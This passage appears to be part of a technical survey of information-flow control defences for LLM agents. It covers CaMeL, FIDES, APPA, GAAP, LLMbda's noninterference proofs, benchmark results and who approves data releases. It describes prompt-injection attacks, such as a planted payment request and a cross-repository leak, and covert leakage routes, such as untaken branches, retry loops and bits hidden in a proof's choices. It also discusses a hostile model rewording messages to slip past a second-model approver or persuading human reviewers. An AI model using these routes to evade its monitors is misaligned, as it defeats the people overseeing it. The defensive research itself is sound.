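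Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. On AgentDojo, label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. They also reduced successful attacks from four out of 949 (0.4%) to zero. Writing the plan in advance, together with the model's own resistance, had already stopped nearly all the attacks.

The pattern was similar when each task was split into two to five successive requests, with completion falling from 62.5% to 35.3%. Saving results worked well. When an earlier result was available, later plans retrieved it about 90% of the time, even with the checks on. But the attack used mostly targets the current request, so it was a weak test of attacks that are stored in saved data and take effect later.

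Most of the lost tasks failed because a legitimate plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input. Girrens and Wang suggest endorsing data after an explicit check, using more detailed labels, and setting separate requirements for each argument.

### APPA: finding a permitted route

When a check blocks a call, APPA, by Kravchenko and colleagues, searches for steps that would make the call acceptable and offers them to the agent. The agent might have to complete a required earlier step, run a trusted program that removes the secrets, or get approval for that exact call. The approval leaves all labels unchanged and can't be reused.

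The agent can also read the data in a temporary copy of its conversation, which Kravchenko and colleagues call a child branch. The copy starts with the original conversation's label, so the agent can't use it to escape restrictions already in force. Before reading anything untrusted in the copy, the agent sets the answer's format in the original conversation. The format may include yes-or-no values, numbers within set limits and choices from a list, but no free text. APPA checks the answer, returns it and discards the copy. For example, an agent could read a public bug report this way and return only a ticket number, severity and component name.

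Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a correctly formatted value can still be false or reveal a secret. Passing the format check alone does not endorse or declassify the value, so whoever deploys APPA must decide which values the original conversation may treat as trusted or release more widely.

APPA's developers tested it on 20 multi-step office scenarios of their own, using GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It completed 87% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With Luna, it completed 88% of tasks, but this fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in either case. These tests are better evidence for typed release than the FIDES tests because they measure how much work depends on typed release.

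Two versions of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the same tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks on them succeeded. This is weak evidence that APPA is better, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies and didn't include several of the scenarios' requirements, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark that others wrote, APPA completed 64% to 77% of tasks and again stopped every attack. One version of FIDES completed more tasks than APPA with DeepSeek, partly because its policy didn't check the route from the agent's memory to the user.

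### GAAP: permission for each item and recipient

The designs so far rely on an honest planner or on labels that mark trusted data. GAAP, presented in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), needs neither because it protects only confidentiality. Its threat model allows an attacker to control the model, its provider and even the user's prompt.

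The model writes its plan in a small language that GAAP can analyse precisely. A database stores private items such as a passport number, and the plan refers to them by name. If a user asks the agent to check in for a flight, GAAP tracks the passport number through the plan and prompts the user for permission before the airline receives it. GAAP saves the answer for future tasks. It also records what the airline received, so if the agent later forwards a confirmation from the airline to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number.

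GAAP lets the model see some results and write a new plan, but everything in the new plan inherits the labels of those results. It also tracks information that leaks through conditions. When it blocks a call, the plan receives an error that carries the same labels as the blocked data, so the plan can't use refusals to leak a secret. An answer from a quarantined model keeps all the labels of its input, however short the answer is.

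Stanley and colleagues report that GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in their tests and reduced task success by at most 10%. But a saved permission applies no matter why the agent sends the data. If the user has let the airline have the passport number, a prompt injection can make the agent send it again at any time. GAAP therefore controls which data goes to whom, but it isn't robust in Myers and colleagues' sense, because an attacker can still trigger any release the user has permitted.

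### Use in Microsoft's products

In June 2026, *Information-flow control* described versions of this approach in Microsoft's software. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support that users must switch on and that doesn't yet cover all tools. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents, includes hidden variables and a quarantined model. GitHub's tool server can label files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and files from private ones as private and trusted.

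These labels stop an attack that researchers had demonstrated about a year earlier. In the attack, a stranger posts a request in a public repository for information from a private one. An agent with access to both reads the request, looks up the answer and posts it publicly. With the labels, the agent's conversation becomes private and untrusted once it has read from both repositories, and the policy then stops the agent from posting publicly. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish without asking anyone.

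In another example, the risk is an honest mistake. Alex asks an agent to answer his unread emails. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Only Alex is allowed to read a reply that draws on both emails, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

Whether the agent stops depends on the policy. Microsoft also gives a sample policy for chat messages that allows any message from a trusted conversation without checking who may read the contents. If a company treated emails between colleagues as trusted, that policy would let the agent send Marco the figures in a chat message. Robust declassification protects Alex from an attacker but not from his own agent's mistake, which the permitted-flow check would catch.

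Microsoft gives no measurements of how these versions perform. It lists constrained decoding, which FIDES's small types rely on, among its plans.

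## What has been proved about agents with endorsement

CaMeL came without a formal proof, and the guarantee for FIDES does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls. Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers whole agents, including any code that a model writes while the agent is running. They designed a small programming language called LLMbda and gave computer-checked proofs of theorems that hold for every program in it.

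### Conversations, generated code and labels

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist almost entirely of functions. An LLMbda program always has a current conversation with a language model, and it can do three things with it:

- `@e` sends the value of e to the model and turns the reply into data or code that the program can use.
- `fork e` runs e in a temporary copy of the conversation, keeps the result and discards the copy.
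- `clear` empties the conversation.

In one example, a program extracts the postcodes from three addresses. It explains the task to the model once and then forks the conversation for each address, so each query includes the instructions but not the other addresses. A program can also create a quarantined model by forking the conversation and clearing the copy. It then asks a question about a stranger's email in the empty copy and keeps only the answer.

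A program can also test whether a value's label may flow to another label, or assert that it may and stop if the assertion fails. Developers can use these checks to write a tool's security policy. For example, a tool that sends emails can start by asserting that the subject and body are trusted.

Code that the model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. If that conversation contains a stranger's email, everything the code computes is untrusted. The theorems therefore hold for any code the model writes, even if an attacker dictated all of it.

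### Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference

The name of the property in the main theorem is easiest to read backwards. Noninterference has its usual meaning. The theorem holds for any lattice of labels, so it covers both confidentiality and integrity.

"Probabilistic" means that the comparison is between the probabilities of each visible result. If a program always finishes, these probabilities must be the same whatever the secret is.

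"Termination-insensitive" means that the secret may affect whether the program finishes, but nothing else that the observer sees. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2022) gives the example of a program that finishes only if a secret number is at most 0. Anyone who sees it finish learns that fact. Allowing such leaks makes the rules less secure but lets programs contain loops that depend on secrets.

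The last two ideas are hard to combine. Suppose a program has a model flip a fair coin and publishes the result, but hangs if the coin lands heads and a certain patient has HIV.

| Patient | Publishes heads | Publishes tails | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not have HIV | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Has HIV | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The diagnosis affects only whether the program finishes, so a termination-insensitive definition should accept the program. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but this wrongly rejects the program, because half of the finished runs publish heads in the first row and none in the second.

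They solved this with a general method from Hunt, Sands and Stucki. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of a visible result q under two different secrets. The two sets of probabilities are compatible if there are numbers ω(q) such that

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

In the example, ω can assign 50% to heads and 50% to tails. If the program always published heads for one secret and tails for the other, ω would have to add up to 2, so the program would fail the condition. The theorem is that every LLMbda program without endorsements gives compatible probabilities for any two starting states that the observer can't tell apart.

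The proof uses a second, hypothetical way of running the program. Whenever a computation comes to depend on hidden data, this version replaces it with an empty placeholder. The hypothetical run can't depend on the secret, and it is at least as likely as the real program to produce each visible result. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω for both secrets.

The theorem also limits the size of the leak. If div(μ) is the probability that the program never finishes, then

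½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (div(μ) + div(ν)).

Both sides equal 25% for the coin program. If a program fails to finish at most 1% of the time under either secret, the left side is at most 1%.

Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* that this leak is usually tolerated because an observer who sees only the end of a program learns at most one bit from whether it finished. They add that a program may leak more if it produces visible output as it runs. For example, a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, and hangs when it reaches a secret number, reveals the whole number.

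LLMbda's theorem concerns final results, but real agents may send several emails before they finish. LLMbda also models all tools and data sources as parts of the program.

### Adding endorsement

Without endorsement, the theorem guarantees both confidentiality and integrity, but the agent can't do some ordinary tasks. Suppose an agent asks a quarantined model to sort a stranger's email into one of a few categories, then tries to reply with the category as the subject line. The category is untrusted because it depends on the email, so the email tool rejects it unless the program endorses it first.

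LLMbda's endorse operation takes a value and a target label. The result gets its integrity from the target and its confidentiality from the value. It also takes on the label of the current point in the program, which includes every condition that led there. Garby and colleagues tested the operation with six small programs:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Endorse an untrusted value. | The value becomes trusted. |
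| Endorse a secret password. | The password stays secret. |
| Endorse a value inside a branch that depends on untrusted data. | The value stays untrusted. |
| Do arithmetic on an endorsed number. | The answer is the same as before endorsement. |
| Give something that isn't a label as the target. | The program stops with an error. |
| Check an untrusted value against a policy, before and after endorsing it. | The check rejects it before and accepts it after. |

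The second test illustrates a general theorem, which Garby and colleagues call insulated noninterference. The main theorem still holds for an observer who ignores integrity labels and considers only who may read the data, however often a program endorses data and whatever untrusted input an attacker supplies. An endorsement therefore can't release a secret, except through termination. But the theorem doesn't guarantee the integrity of an endorsed value. If the program endorses an account number from a stranger's email, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent sending money to that account.

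The same proof would work with the two kinds of label swapped, and would then cover a language with declassification but no endorsement, in which only integrity stayed intact. Garby and colleagues note that the condition becomes vacuous if a program may change the whole label, so the theorem isn't useful for a language with both operations. The hospital has to endorse the query and declassify the count, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about its release program.

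The third test matters because the model may write endorsements into its own code. If the model has read a stranger's email in that conversation, its code runs under an untrusted label and any endorsements in it have no effect, so an attacker can't make data trusted just by getting the model to write "endorse".

But this protection fails if the program endorsed the stranger's text before putting it in the conversation. The generated code then runs as trusted, and its endorsements take effect. To stop one endorsement from leading to others, Garby and colleagues suggest marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse it again, and generated code would have to use this restricted version of endorsement. They also describe a version that endorses only values from a fixed list of n, so each endorsement should pass on at most log₂ n bits of an attacker's choice. Both versions are ordinary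 LLMbda functions, so the existing theorems still apply, but nobody has yet proved what the restrictions achieve.

### The untaken branch and the retry loop

While designing LLMbda, Garby and colleagues found two ways for information to escape CaMeL's labels. One is a case of Denning's implicit flows. If a program skips a branch, a variable that the branch would have changed keeps its old label.

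A short program shows how much this can leak. The variable hiv is secret and holds 0 or 1, while a and b are public to begin with:

```
a := 1; b := 1
if hiv = 1 then a := 0
if a = 1 then b := 0
```

| hiv | a at the end | b at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, labelled secret | 1, labelled public |
| 0 | 1, labelled public | 0, labelled public |

Either way, b equals hiv and has a public label. The program can do the same for every patient in turn.

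LLMbda stops a program before it changes anything public inside a branch that depends on a secret. Only the conversation can change in LLMbda, so the rule applies to sending messages. For example, a program might send "Set x = true" to a public conversation only if a secret is true. When the secret is true, LLMbda stops the program before it sends the message. Someone who sees the program stop learns one bit, but the program can't leak another after it stops.

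A retry loop undermines this argument. When a plan fails, CaMeL's planner receives an error message and writes a new plan. The loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels, so each new attempt starts with clean labels even though the planner has information from the last one. If each attempt leaks one bit and the number of attempts is unlimited, the total leak is unlimited too. CaMeL's developers knew about the problem and censor the error messages, but they have not proved that this is enough.

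A guarantee based on labels holds only where the labels are tracked. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that tracking also ends at the boundary between two agents. In their example, a coordinating agent gets a list of job applicants from a database agent and asks a third agent to send Julie a summary. All three use CaMeL. An instruction that an attacker planted in the database ends up in the summary. The third agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planner reads the instruction and emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

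Their remedy passes instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data. They tested it with five models and 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with the remedy. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their system still has the gap involving untaken branches. It avoids the other gap because it never retries a failed plan.

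### The banking experiment

Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda called Randori. Like CaMeL, it writes a plan before it reads any untrusted data, but it first practises on an invented bank account and invented files. It can retry freely up to a set limit, because the errors can't reveal anything about the real account. It then writes a final plan, which may contain endorsements, and runs it on the real data.

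Randori was tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. The 16 tasks and nine attacks make 144 pairs. Three repetitions with each model gave 1,296 runs with an attack and 144 without. The table gives the share of tasks completed in the runs without an attack.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori, no endorsement | – | 62.5% | 54.2% |
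| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7% | – | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | – | 37.5% |

Randori therefore completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and nearly twice as many as CaMeL did with them. Part of the difference comes from endorsement, which lets the agent do tasks such as paying a bill described in a file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had also attributed many of CaMeL's failures to treating all untrusted inputs as equally risky. But Randori's tools also had somewhat looser policies than CaMeL's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of endorsement. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more.

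Two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded, but most of the attacks were easy to stop. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attacker needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never include, so writing the plan in advance was enough to stop the attack. The other 47 pairs account for 423 of the attacks and both successes. Even with its checks off, CaMeL let through only five attacks in 622 completed runs. The experiment is better evidence that an agent with strict label tracking can do useful work than that the tracking makes it safer.

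### How an attack can succeed despite a correct theorem

Both successful attacks were against GPT-5.2 on the same task. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a request for a different payment. The agent had decided to trust the file before reading it, so it endorsed the attacker's payment details and sent the money.

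This doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem protects secrets when a program endorses data, and the attack didn't reveal any. Information flow control can't distinguish the attacker's request from a genuine bill, because both are payment requests in untrusted text. Without the endorsement, the payment tool would reject both. The CaMeL paper reports the same kind of attack in its tests and places it outside the threat model.

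Garby and colleagues also proved that their interpreter produces each result with the probability the theory gives it, so their theorems apply to the software they ran. The proof assumes that a model's replies follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the conversation so far. Tool developers must also label every data source correctly and put a check in every sensitive tool. If someone labels a stranger's file as trusted, the proof remains correct but doesn't protect the user.

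A hostile planner whose plan contains no endorsements can do only what the tools' checks allow, even if an attacker controls the model completely. But if the planner is allowed to endorse data, it can endorse all of it, and the integrity checks then stop nothing. A hospital that doubts its model's aims would have only the confidentiality guarantee left if it let the model write endorsements.

### Endorsing data that its author could not read

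LLMbda's endorse operation can make secret, untrusted data trusted while keeping it secret. Transparent endorsement forbids this. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, Bob can submit Alice's secret bid plus one, and an auctioneer program in LLMbda could endorse it. The program satisfies insulated noninterference because both bids stay secret, but Bob has still used a secret he couldn't read to choose a trusted value.

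LLMbda therefore lacks nonmalleability. Its rule against endorsing a value twice doesn't provide it, because Bob needs only one endorsement. This would be more serious if the language had declassification, because a program could then endorse the model's patient count and declassify it, as Askarov and Myers's rules allow.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) also proves integrity guarantees for agents that endorse data, but only for the notes an agent saves between sessions. It applies nonmalleable information flow to these notes. If the agent summarises a web page in its own words, the note keeps the page's untrusted label. The note can lead to a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm the details or the user authorises that exact payment. A computer checked all 3,270 reachable states of a model with three memory slots and up to two sessions.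 However, the model's labels record only integrity, so they can't express the rule that Bob breaks.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that remains useful after an endorsement. The agent can't read untrusted data in its memory until a reviewer, who may be the user or another model, sees the exact value and confirms it. The guarantee compares two runs that have the same starting state, user input and random choices but different untrusted data. If the reviewer sees the same things and makes the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves the same in both.

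An attacker can therefore influence the agent only through what the reviewer sees. LLMbda's theorem doesn't include this kind of integrity guarantee. The guarantee still wouldn't stop the attack on the banking agent if the reviewer mistook the false bill for a real one.

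## Who approves a release: trusted code, a second model or a person

PerMIT's guarantee is only as reliable as its reviewer's judgement, and the same is true of any release point. In current systems, trusted code, a second model or a person decides whether a given query, count or payment may go through.

| Approver | What it checks | What can fool it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted code | whether a value has the right form, stays within set limits and goes to the right place | a permitted value that is wrong or harmful | milliseconds per check, but engineers must write a rule for each kind of value |
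| A second model | whether a text reveals a secret, or whether the evidence supports it | wording that nobody tested it on | extra model calls, and some harmless output blocked |
| A person | whether the release makes sense in context | fatigue, persuasion and signals too subtle to notice | staff time for every request |

### Narrow releases by trusted code

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* allows each approved value to be used in only one place. Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed test, part of which an outsider may have written, and must name the file to repair. The model proposes a path, and trusted code puts it in standard form, looks it up in the current copy of the project and checks that the task is allowed to change that file. The code then releases the path for use only in the file-path field of this action, so the same text can't choose the tool or the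 command to run. Dates and times go through the same steps.

Approvals need more care because an attacker can write "approved" in the log, so the system does not treat that word as proof of approval. The model may propose a reference to an approval, and code then checks the trusted records to see whether that approval exists and covers this action.

Checking the format alone would not be enough, because an attacker's choice of tool can be well formed. A format check let the unauthorised action through in all 192 test cases. When releases were tied to a destination, the system blocked every unauthorised action and still accepted all the legitimate ones.

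A file path can do little by itself, but a software patch or database command can do almost anything. For a patch, trusted code works out which files would change and how, and ties the approval to that change. Somebody still has to write the validator that decides whether the change is acceptable, and the paper does not claim that its validators are complete. On 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action got through and the agent completed 231. In 73 of the others, the system couldn't parse the model's output, and in 61 it authorised nothing. In the remaining 35, it ran an authorised change that didn't complete the task, a failure that checking authorisation would not catch.

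The checks run quickly, and most of the work is in writing the rules. The tests needed policies for 24 kinds of action with 149 fields in total, plus 141 tests of the validators. An initial audit of those policies found 18 problems, including a policy that accepted an approval written in ordinary prose. The hospital's rules for its patient count would be easier to write, because a query has only a few fields, each with an obvious list or range of permitted values.

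### Summaries by rule and releases that work once

An agent sometimes needs to know roughly what a secret document contains. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps the document in a trusted store and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary, such as the vendor, amount and due date of an invoice. A program writes the summary by fixed rules, without calling a model. It keeps at most eight fields or items at each level of the document, cuts text fields off at 512 characters and replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with placeholders.

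This stops an untrusted model from choosing what the summary contains, but the summary can still hold a lot of information. A single field of 512 printable characters can carry more than 3,300 bits, and many doctor's notes are short enough to fit in it whole. Ma and Schmid assume that an attacker may control the agent completely, so they treat the summary as declassified. A hospital that used this method would have to accept that anything in the summary could reach anyone the agent can write to.

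The tests of SecureClaw used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. On AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks in multi-agent systems, SecureClaw reduced the share of attacked scenarios with a leak from 94% to 3.2%. On AgentDojo, 4 of 629 attacks succeeded. In all four, the policy allowed the action, but the attacker had picked the wrong recipient or object, or the policy had failed to tie the action to its context. A more detailed policy would probably have stopped them. Each policy check took about 15 milliseconds, compared with at least half a second for a typical model call.

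*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) uses code to limit how often a release can happen. Before an agent can send sensitive data to a recipient who may receive it only conditionally, a person has to approve the message. The code ties the approval to that exact message, its recipient, the current versions of the source documents and a deadline, and the approval works only once. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message was sent, the approval counts as used. The data keeps its secret label throughout, so the next message that contains it needs a new approval, a protection that GAAP's saved permissions lack.

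In Zhang's design, one-time permission to send a secret also doesn't affect integrity. It never makes an untrusted value trusted, so an approver can't accidentally endorse a value while declassifying it.

### Proof checking as endorsement

Trusted code can approve much more than a path or a date if the answer comes with a proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge published no version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

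Nobody could have approved that by reading it, but volunteers certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they checked:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file.
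3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The steps are valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted them.

Only the first item requires human judgement about meaning, and it concerns a short statement instead of 17 million lines. This is endorsement in nearly ideal conditions. The proof started as untrusted text from a language model, and mathematicians can now rely on the theorem without trusting Claude or Alpöge, though they do have to trust the checkers. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Claude wrote one of these checkers, con-leche. A verdict from con-leche alone would have been weak evidence, but Lean's official checker and several from third parties gave the same result.

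The check settles whether the theorem holds. As Torres points out, it doesn't explain the proof. It also can't determine why the model chose this proof from the many that would have passed. A model that had read the hospital's 1,000 records could encode information about them in that choice. Even one choice between two variable names on each line would let a proof of this length carry 17,000 bits about each patient. The hospital could prevent most of this leakage by fixing the statement in advance, checking the proof inside and releasing only whether it passed.

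Most useful outputs, such as a recruitment leaflet, have no formal statement to prove, so formal proof is better suited to the approver's own code. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud division verified Cedar, its language for writing access rules. Engineers built a model of Cedar in Lean, proved security properties of the model, and then compared its behaviour with that of the production software. The proofs cover only the model, so the evidence that the production software matches it comes from testing.

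### A second model that answers SAFE or BLOCKED

Code can't detect whether a paragraph paraphrases a patient's record, so many systems ask the agent to consider privacy before it writes anything. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) show in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that this can fail badly, even without prompt injection. In one attack, an outsider gives the agent a page of true and invented facts about someone and asks it to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing secret, but the outsider can see which facts are true from the entries it leaves.

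Their alternative, FlowSeal, takes the release decision away from the agent. Ordinary code intercepts every message or document the agent tries to send out. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, the code gives a separate model the proposed output and the protected records the agent may have used. The model answers SAFE or BLOCKED without giving reasons, since those could also leak information. It never sees the conversation in which the outsider made the request.

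The table shows the share of protected items that leaked under each of the three new attacks. For comparison, it includes a defence that tells the agent to follow a strict procedure for getting consent.

| Attack | Agent follows a consent procedure | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask it to delete false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Ask by email and collect the answer on a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

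With FlowSeal, between 0% and 3.3% of items leaked across the eight attacks tested. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defence. It raised the cost of a run from about 9 cents to 11 and made the run 37% slower.

The second model accounts for much of this result. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that let everything through to unknown recipients, leakage in the shared-page attack rose to 24.9%. A rule that blocked everything kept leakage at 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. FlowSeal also withheld too much when disclosure was right. In a test where the owner of the data would consent if asked, it shared the requested items 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, partly because FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often.

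FlowSeal's model does less than the word "declassifier" suggests. Its instructions define SAFE output as containing nothing that anyone could derive from a protected record. A correct patient count comes from the records, so the model should block it, just as it should block a false one. The model can correct an overcautious label, for example by recognising that an answer about visiting hours is harmless even though the agent has read a patient's record. Any output that does draw on the records needs the owner's consent.

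The hospital could rewrite the instructions to permit counts, but the second model would then have to check whether 37 was correct. A program does that better if the criteria are codes. If they depend on free-text notes, the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. It would also probably pass a reply that signalled a diagnosis by giving the visiting hours as "14:00" instead of "2 pm". Shim and colleagues assume that the agent is honest and leave prompt injection out of their threat model, so a hospital can learn little from their leakage figures about a model it distrusts.

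### Approving a use as well as a text

A text that is safe to show one recipient may be unsafe to store or forward, so *MNC* attaches conditions to each release. The application's developers first list the forms a disclosure could take. For example, if a scheduling agent knows why someone is unavailable, it could send the full explanation, a redacted summary or only one free time. The system picks the least revealing form that still lets the recipient do its job, using either fixed rules or a learned estimate of risk. Each release has a stated purpose, recipient and expiry time, and specifies whether other agents may log it, forward it or save it to memory. The same limits apply to anything derived from the release.

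In one test, the text stayed the same and only the enforcement changed. A declassifier that controlled only the wording permitted 99.9% of the forbidden later uses, while *MNC* permitted 0.4% and still delivered 99.6% of the legitimate messages. The gap is unsurprising because the first system couldn't block anything after release, but the failure is realistic. A hospital might approve a count for one researcher and later find it in a memory that every agent in the building can read. *MNC* can't enforce its conditions outside the system, so the researcher could still forward an email containing the count.

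Some tasks can't be done with a harmless summary. On 400 cases that mostly required evidence drawn from private data, sharing everything solved 86.5% of tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. With *MNC*, exposure fell to 4.2% and success to 68.4%. Passing the difficult cases to a trusted program that does the private computation raised success to 80.4%, with 1.6% exposure. The program had to handle 41.6% of the cases, so much of the improvement came from relying on a trusted component.

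### Whether a probabilistic approver can support a guarantee

FlowSeal comes with a theorem that content derived from a protected record never reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the second model wrongly outputs SAFE. The proof is short because the code sends every outgoing message through the second model's check and the agent can't skip it. The theorem is useful because it confines the possible failures to that check, but it doesn't limit how often the second model fails.

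Test results can't supply that limit. Two of the older attacks leaked nothing in 315 runs each. If the runs were independent, this would rule out a true leak rate above about 1% for those attacks, with 95% confidence. The result wouldn't apply to attacks that nobody has tried. Shim and colleagues suggest one such attack, splitting a fact across several messages that each look harmless. FlowSeal also lets the agent reword a blocked message and try again. That helps an honest agent, but a hostile one could use it to search for wording that the second model misses.

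An approver's error rate can also depend heavily on what it is asked. In *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested a model that decides whether a system may publish an answer, using 900 answers. Human annotators had marked 302 of them as containing claims the evidence didn't support. The table compares the production version, which asks about several qualities at once, with a simpler prompt that asks only whether the evidence supports every claim. Both used the same 14-billion-parameter model.

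| Prompt | Unsupported answers accepted | Supported answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Production version | 291 of 302 (96.4%) | 95.2% |
| Simpler version | 41 of 302 (13.6%) | 66.9% |

The production version was barely better than no check at all, but it returned a correctly formatted verdict almost every time, so an engineer who watched only for technical errors would have missed the problem. The test used small models and measured factual support, not secrecy, so the figures may not apply to a stronger model protecting patient records. The result is still a good reason to compare a model's decisions with human labels before relying on them.

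Differential privacy depends on random noise and still gives a guarantee, because trusted code draws the noise from a known distribution whatever the data contains. A model that approves releases can't give the same kind of guarantee, because nobody knows the distribution of its errors and an attacker can choose inputs that cause them.

Adding a model to the release process doesn't weaken a guarantee much if the model can refuse a release but not permit one. Suppose trusted code allows k possible replies and a second model can veto any of them. Even if an attacker controls both models, an outsider can see only one of the k replies or a refusal, so the veto adds at most one bit to each answer. If the second model makes mistakes, the hospital loses some useful answers. Zhang uses a classifier in roughly this way. The classifier can stop an automatic approval or send the request to a person,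 but it can't grant a permission that the fixed rules would withhold.

### A person

A person can notice things that nobody wrote a rule for. A hospital employee might wonder why a researcher asks for the number of patients with HIV, then asks again excluding patients with a particular date of birth. Code would catch this only if an engineer had anticipated it.

A human reviewer would probably miss a false count. To check whether the correct number is 37 or 38, the reviewer would have to go through the 1,000 records again, which is the work the hospital wanted the model to do. The reviewer also needs clearance to see whatever the decision depends on, so the hospital can't give the job to an outside contractor without first sharing the secrets.

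Approval fatigue is a more familiar problem. Suppose a reviewer gets 200 requests a day, and only one request in a month of 20 working days is harmful. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.975% of the time, and nothing in the daily work would show that they weren't reading the requests. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this when they let CaMeL ask the user for permission. Most tests of agents assume that fatigue doesn't occur, as Kolluri and colleagues did when they counted approvals. Ma and Schmid had a program click "confirm" on any request that the policy allowed. Such tests can measure how many requests people would get, but not how well they would decide.

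Reducing the number of requests is therefore very important, and Prudentia is useful because it does this. Its results don't show, however, that people would read the few requests that remain. A hospital could test whether its staff read them by occasionally inserting a request that they should refuse.

An AI can also try to persuade a reviewer to approve a release. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is indirect evidence, because reviewers at a release point expect to be careful and may see only a short request. Still, it gives reason to doubt that an expert reviewer would resist a capable model that can talk to them at length.

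The obvious precaution is to keep the model's arguments for approval away from the reviewer. Agent libOS builds a standard preview of the request, so the reviewer can judge the action itself. This works for a payment or a query, but a reviewer has to read a report to approve it, and the model may have included its arguments in the text.

Zhang also limits what a mistaken reviewer can do. A person's approval is only one of several conditions, and it can't replace a missing permission or override the limits of the task. A reviewer whom the model has persuaded can therefore release only what the code allows a person to release. In the hospital, the code could refuse any query about a single patient, whatever the reviewer decides.

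### Changes between approval and use

Approval is only useful if the system releases exactly what was approved. An agent could, for example, change the recipient of an email after a reviewer approves it. SecureClaw prevents this by computing a keyed fingerprint of the complete request, including the recipient, channel and document version. A separate program, the only one that can send anything, computes the fingerprint again and rejects the request if the two differ. It rejected all 25 attempts to alter, forge or reuse an approval and accepted all four legitimate requests.

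Alpay and Alpay apply the same idea to published answers. An approval covers the exact text, the request and the rules in force, so changing one character of the text invalidates the approval. They proved that reusing an approval for a different text requires finding two texts with the same fingerprint, which is thought to be infeasible for the function they use. The proof doesn't depend on the approver judging well, so an attacker could still get a new approval for a harmful edit. That would not be difficult with a checker that accepts 96% of unsupported answers.

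Checking an answer again after it has been edited may not help. In one experiment, a model revised 65 answers that a checker had approved. The system published each revision if the checker accepted it and otherwise used the original. Errors were 9.2 percentage points more common than if the system had kept all the originals, but the uncertainty range is −1.7 to 19.6 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

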